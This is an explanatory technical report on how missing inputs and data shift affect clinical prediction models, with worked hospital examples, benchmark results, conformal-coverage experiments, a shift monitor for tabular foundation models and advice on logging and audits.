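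When only the base rate changes and the tests work as before, an engineer can correct the predictions by multiplying the odds of disease by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. For example, if the base rate rises from 10% to 30%, the probability of disease after a positive B rises from 31% to 63%. In practice, the base rate is rarely the only thing that changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, studied retinal-scan classifiers that often gave the same wrong answer after small changes to the image. Correcting for a different mix of classes in the test data removed about 40% of the gap between the classifiers' accuracy and their consistency. The images were complete, so this result concerns a changed population, not missing inputs.

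### Adapting to an ignorable shift

According to Rockenschaub and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of missingness shift and first proved that ignorable shifts reduce to *covariate shift*. In covariate shift, some kinds of input become more common and others rarer, but the right answer for each stays the same.

A model can still do badly after an ignorable shift, because it may have learned little about a pattern that was rare in training. The usual remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training case by its frequency in use divided by its frequency in training. If 5% of the training records lack test B, but half of the new hospital's records do, each training record without B gets a weight of 10 and each record with B gets about 0.53. In this simple case, the hospital only has to count how often B is missing and needs no new diagnoses. But weighting doesn't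 add information, so if only 20 training patients lacked B, the model may memorize them.

This all assumes that the record shows which inputs are missing. If the software enters lost results as "negative", as with the bad placeholder described earlier, even a change in the rate of random losses changes the right prediction. For a patient with a positive A and a B recorded as negative, the right prediction is 23% if the laboratory loses 5% of B samples and 40% if it loses half.

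### Whether to use informative gaps

A developer who compares models on held-out data from the hospital that supplied the training data will tend to prefer one that uses gaps in the data as information, because it predicts better there. Rockenschaub and colleagues warn that the reasons for the gaps often change later. Scans become cheaper, clinical guidelines change, and the model itself can influence which data doctors collect.

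If doctors skip test B whenever the model predicts a low risk from the recorded inputs, instead of using their own judgement, a missing result adds no information beyond those inputs. But the model would still lower its prediction, as though a doctor had examined the patient and seen no cause for concern.

Removing the indicator for missing values doesn't solve the problem, because the doctors' choices also affect what the available results mean. Test B gives the right result for 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy. The table compares the right predictions at the first hospital with those at a hospital where the choice of whom to test is unrelated to who is ill.

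| Result of test B | Doctors choose whom to test | Testing is unrelated to illness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 1.4% | 10% |
| Positive | 67% | 31% |
| Negative | 11% | 2.7% |

A developer who trained only on the first hospital's tested patients would get the 67% and the 11%. For a patient without a result, the model would predict 33%, the base rate among tested patients. At the hospital with the broken machine, that would overstate the risk more than threefold.

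To get the right-hand column, the developer has to correct for how doctors chose patients. One way is to weight each tested patient by 1 divided by the chance that someone with the same diagnosis gets the test. The 90 tested ill patients then count as 100 and the 180 tested healthy ones as 900, as if everyone had been tested. This works here because the chances are known and depend only on the diagnosis. It is consistent with Rockenschaub and colleagues' view that, when the original gaps are informative, only an explicit description of why inputs go missing may lead to robust predictions.

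Each model is right at one hospital and wrong at the other. The next table shows the harm per 1,000 patients, assuming that leaving an ill patient untreated does 19 units of harm, treating a healthy one does 1, and the doctor treats everyone whose predicted risk of illness is above 5%.

| Model | First hospital | Hospital with the broken machine |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the gaps | 370 | 1,900 |
| Corrected to ignore the gaps | 1,098 | 900 |

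On these numbers, using the gaps does less harm on average unless the machine is broken for more than about 42% of patients. But the extra harm falls entirely on patients who arrive while it is broken, and the model gives no sign that anything is wrong. A hospital that can't monitor why its inputs are missing may reasonably prefer the corrected model.

A better solution is to record *why* the result is missing. Suppose the machine at the first hospital breaks and doctors go on ordering the test as before. A patient whose doctor ordered the test has a 33% risk, and one whose doctor didn't has a 1.4% risk, so the order is informative even without the result. A model that is told separately whether the test was ordered and whether a result came back doesn't treat a result lost to the broken machine as a sign that the patient is healthy. This stops working once doctors learn about the fault and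 stop ordering the test.

Rockenschaub and colleagues also compared several common prediction methods in experiments. Any method that learns the reference prediction is in theory safe under an ignorable shift, but the methods they tested were not reliably robust, and different methods coped with different shifts. Their own neural network, NeuMISE, predicted competitively and was comparatively robust to ignorable shifts. When the shift was not ignorable, neither using nor disregarding the pattern of missing inputs recovered the reference prediction, but disregarding it helped most when the pattern had been highly informative.

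The hospital example illustrates the last finding. If the first hospital's doctors had tested 30% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, the model would have learned to predict an 8.9% chance of illness for patients without a test result. Learning from missing results would then have helped it little at the first hospital and hurt it little at the second. Missing inputs that are strongly informative about the outcome improve a model's test score most, but they also do the most damage when their relationship to the outcome changes.

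### When a whole column of data disappears

A broken machine removes the same input from every record. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested how models for tabular data respond to this, using 12 public datasets on subjects such as credit, heart disease and electricity. They trained each model on complete data, removed some inputs at test time, and filled each gap with the training mean or, for categorical inputs, the most frequent value. The table shows the average fall in accuracy on the four datasets with two possible answers.

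| Model | 20% of inputs withdrawn | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 7.6% | 21.8% | 26.1% | 32.8% |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 3.5% | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.8% |
| TabPFN (pretrained on artificial tables) | 4.8% | 11.8% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) | 2.4% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3 8B (general language model) | 4.5% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 24.4% |
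| TabLLM (language model adapted to tables) | 2.2% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 6.6% |
| UniPredict (language model adapted to tables) | 1.9% | 3.8% | 5.8% | 7.4% |

XGBoost lost about three times as much accuracy as the basic neural network when 20% or 40% of the inputs were missing. It had trained only on complete records, and a decision tree that splits on a missing input sends every case down the same branch at that split. This is consistent with XGBoost's strong results in the imputation benchmarks, where its training records also had gaps.

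Cheng and colleagues see promise in the language models adapted to tables, which lost the least accuracy. But small losses are hard to interpret without knowing each model's starting accuracy, because a model that always gave the most common answer would lose none. Llama 3 8B also dates from April 2024, so we can learn little from its result about current language models.

Performance fell roughly in proportion to the importance of the withdrawn inputs, as ranked by how strongly each correlated with the outcome, so a hospital could estimate in advance which machine's failure would reduce performance most. Correlation can mislead when inputs overlap, because a strongly correlated input may be easy to replace with another.

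Unlike much of the research on shift, the benchmark concerns missing inputs. But it measures only classifiers' accuracy and how well they rank cases, so it doesn't show whether they also became less confident. It also includes no models retrained without the withdrawn inputs, so it doesn't show how much of XGBoost's 32.8% loss was unavoidable.

### Calibration and coverage after a shift

Ovadia and colleagues reported in 2019 that calibration done on old data tends to get worse when the data change. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) cite this result in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, and their own experiment shows how large the failure can be for conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage only if new cases resemble the calibration cases.

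One study tested the effect of noise rather than missing inputs. It calibrated a rule-based classifier's sets of answers for 90% coverage on clean data, then added random noise to every input. With noise as large as each input's normal spread, the classifier's accuracy, averaged over seven datasets, fell to 50.2%, and coverage of the ordinary conformal sets fell from about 90% to 55.0%. The sets still contained only about 1.09 answers on average, so a user who judged uncertainty by their size would have noticed almost nothing.

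Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also calibrated sets with a different score from the same classifier, one that accounts for how well its rules match the new case. These sets grew from 1.35 to 4.10 answers and covered the truth 77.3% of the time. The growth is a much better warning, but coverage is still below the promised 90%, and a list of four answers may be of little use.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of missing inputs, they removed one input from the model, trained on cases from the lower half of that input's range, and tested on cases from the upper half. The population had therefore changed in a way the model couldn't observe, as when a hospital that doesn't record age starts to receive older patients. On ten datasets, ordinary conformal sets covered the truth 66.7% of the time and contained 1.03 answers on average. The alternative score did only slightly better, with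 69.7% coverage and 1.36 answers. It could widen its sets when noise made the inputs look strange, but the change in an unrecorded input was apparently much harder to detect.

The broken machine has a similar effect on conformal prediction. Suppose the first hospital calibrates its model for at least 95% coverage. Patients with a positive B get both answers, "ill" and "healthy", and everyone else gets only "healthy". These sets contain the correct answer for 97% of the first hospital's patients. At the second hospital, everyone gets only "healthy", so coverage drops to 90% and the sets miss every ill patient. The average set even shrinks from 1.11 answers to 1.

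### Warnings from tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL are *tabular foundation models*, which their developers trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes, they predict the outcomes of new cases without further training. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) developed CALD, a monitor that warns when a change in the data is likely to harm such a model. CALD doesn't need the true outcomes of the new cases.

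These models compare a new case with past ones and average information from those that resemble it. According to their theory, if no past case is similar, the average covers all of them about equally, so every such case ends up with nearly the same internal representation. The prediction should then be nearly constant too, much like the reversion that Kang and colleagues found in ordinary networks. A complete collapse to a constant prediction is an idealized limit, which they derived for a simplified model and extremely unfamiliar data.

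CALD doesn't look for constant predictions directly. It tests how easily the model can change its answers:

1. It sets aside some familiar cases with known outcomes, called anchors, and takes a batch of new cases.
2. It briefly trains the last part of the model to stay right on the anchors while contradicting its own original answers on the new batch.
3. It measures the model's loss on the anchors afterwards.
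4. It raises an alarm if this loss is lower than in 95% of earlier trials with familiar batches.

The two goals conflict when the new cases are familiar, because changing the model's answers for the batch also changes its answers for similar anchors. When the cases are unfamiliar, the model can contradict itself on them with little effect on the anchors, so the anchor loss is lower.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tried this on 14 datasets. In seven of them, the change lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. With TabICL, CALD detected at least 99% of the harmful batches in six of these seven datasets and 71% in the other. But CALD is prone to false alarms. With either model, it raised an alarm for more than 90% of batches on a bank marketing dataset and a diabetes patient dataset, where the changes did little or no harm.

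A much simpler monitor, based on the model's ordinary confidence, did almost as well as CALD. Averaged over the seven harmful changes, the simple monitor and CALD with TabICL each detected about 95% of batches. CALD correctly raised no alarm for 57% of the harmless batches, compared with 45% for the simple monitor. The settings behind CALD's main results came partly from data with known shifts, which a hospital wouldn't have in advance, although a fixed setting gave similar average detection.

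These tests concern changes in the population or the source of the data, not missing inputs, and Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues exclude engineering errors. At the second hospital, a record without test B resembles most of the training data, since 73% of those records also lacked it. The model's average confidence rises there from 94% to 99%, so a monitor that only flags drops in confidence would miss the problem.

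### What to log and check in use

For every prediction, the software should store which inputs were missing, the reason if known, the values used to fill them in, the model version, and the probability the model returned. A hospital can then make three regular checks.

Checking the **missing rate of each input** is the fastest way to detect a broken machine. At the first hospital, 73% of patients normally lack test B, so the chance that 20 patients in a row lack it is about 0.2%. Inputs from the same device also need a count of how often they are missing together, because they can all disappear at once.

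The share of patients missing test B can stay the same while the reason it is missing changes. If the machine worked for a random 27% of patients, 73% would still lack B, but the right prediction for them would be 10%. The hospital can check for such a change by comparing how often B is missing among patients with different observed inputs. When doctors choose whom to test, B is missing for 45% of patients with a positive A and 79% of those with a negative A. When the losses are random, it is missing for 73% of both groups. This comparison doesn't require diagnoses, but it works only if some observed input is related to the doctors' reasons.

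Measuring the model's confidence separately for each pattern of missing inputs helps distinguish changes in the model's behaviour from changes in how common each pattern is. The average over all patients mixes the two. A sudden jump in confidence within one pattern may indicate a technical fault, such as a software update that replaces a mean with a code of −9. But measuring confidence within each pattern can't reveal the broken machine, because the model gives patients without test B the same 1.4% risk at both hospitals. The average predicted risk over all patients does reveal it, by falling from 10% to 1.4%. If the hospital has no reason to think its patients have become healthier, it should investigate.

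The hospital needs true outcomes to tell whether a missing input still means the same thing. It could randomly choose 100 patients without test B and find out some other way whether they have the disease. If the model is still right, one or two should be ill, but if the gaps have become uninformative, about ten should be. An alarm set at five or more ill patients would go off about 1% of the time in the first case and about 98% of the time in the second.

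The audit has to check each common pattern of missing inputs separately, compare predicted risks with actual frequencies as well as count correct predictions, and include patients with a low predicted risk. If the hospital audits only patients who had the test, it will never check the predictions that went wrong. Routine diagnoses are not enough either, because patients with a low predicted risk may get no follow-up, and the hospital would then record some ill patients as correctly predicted to be healthy.
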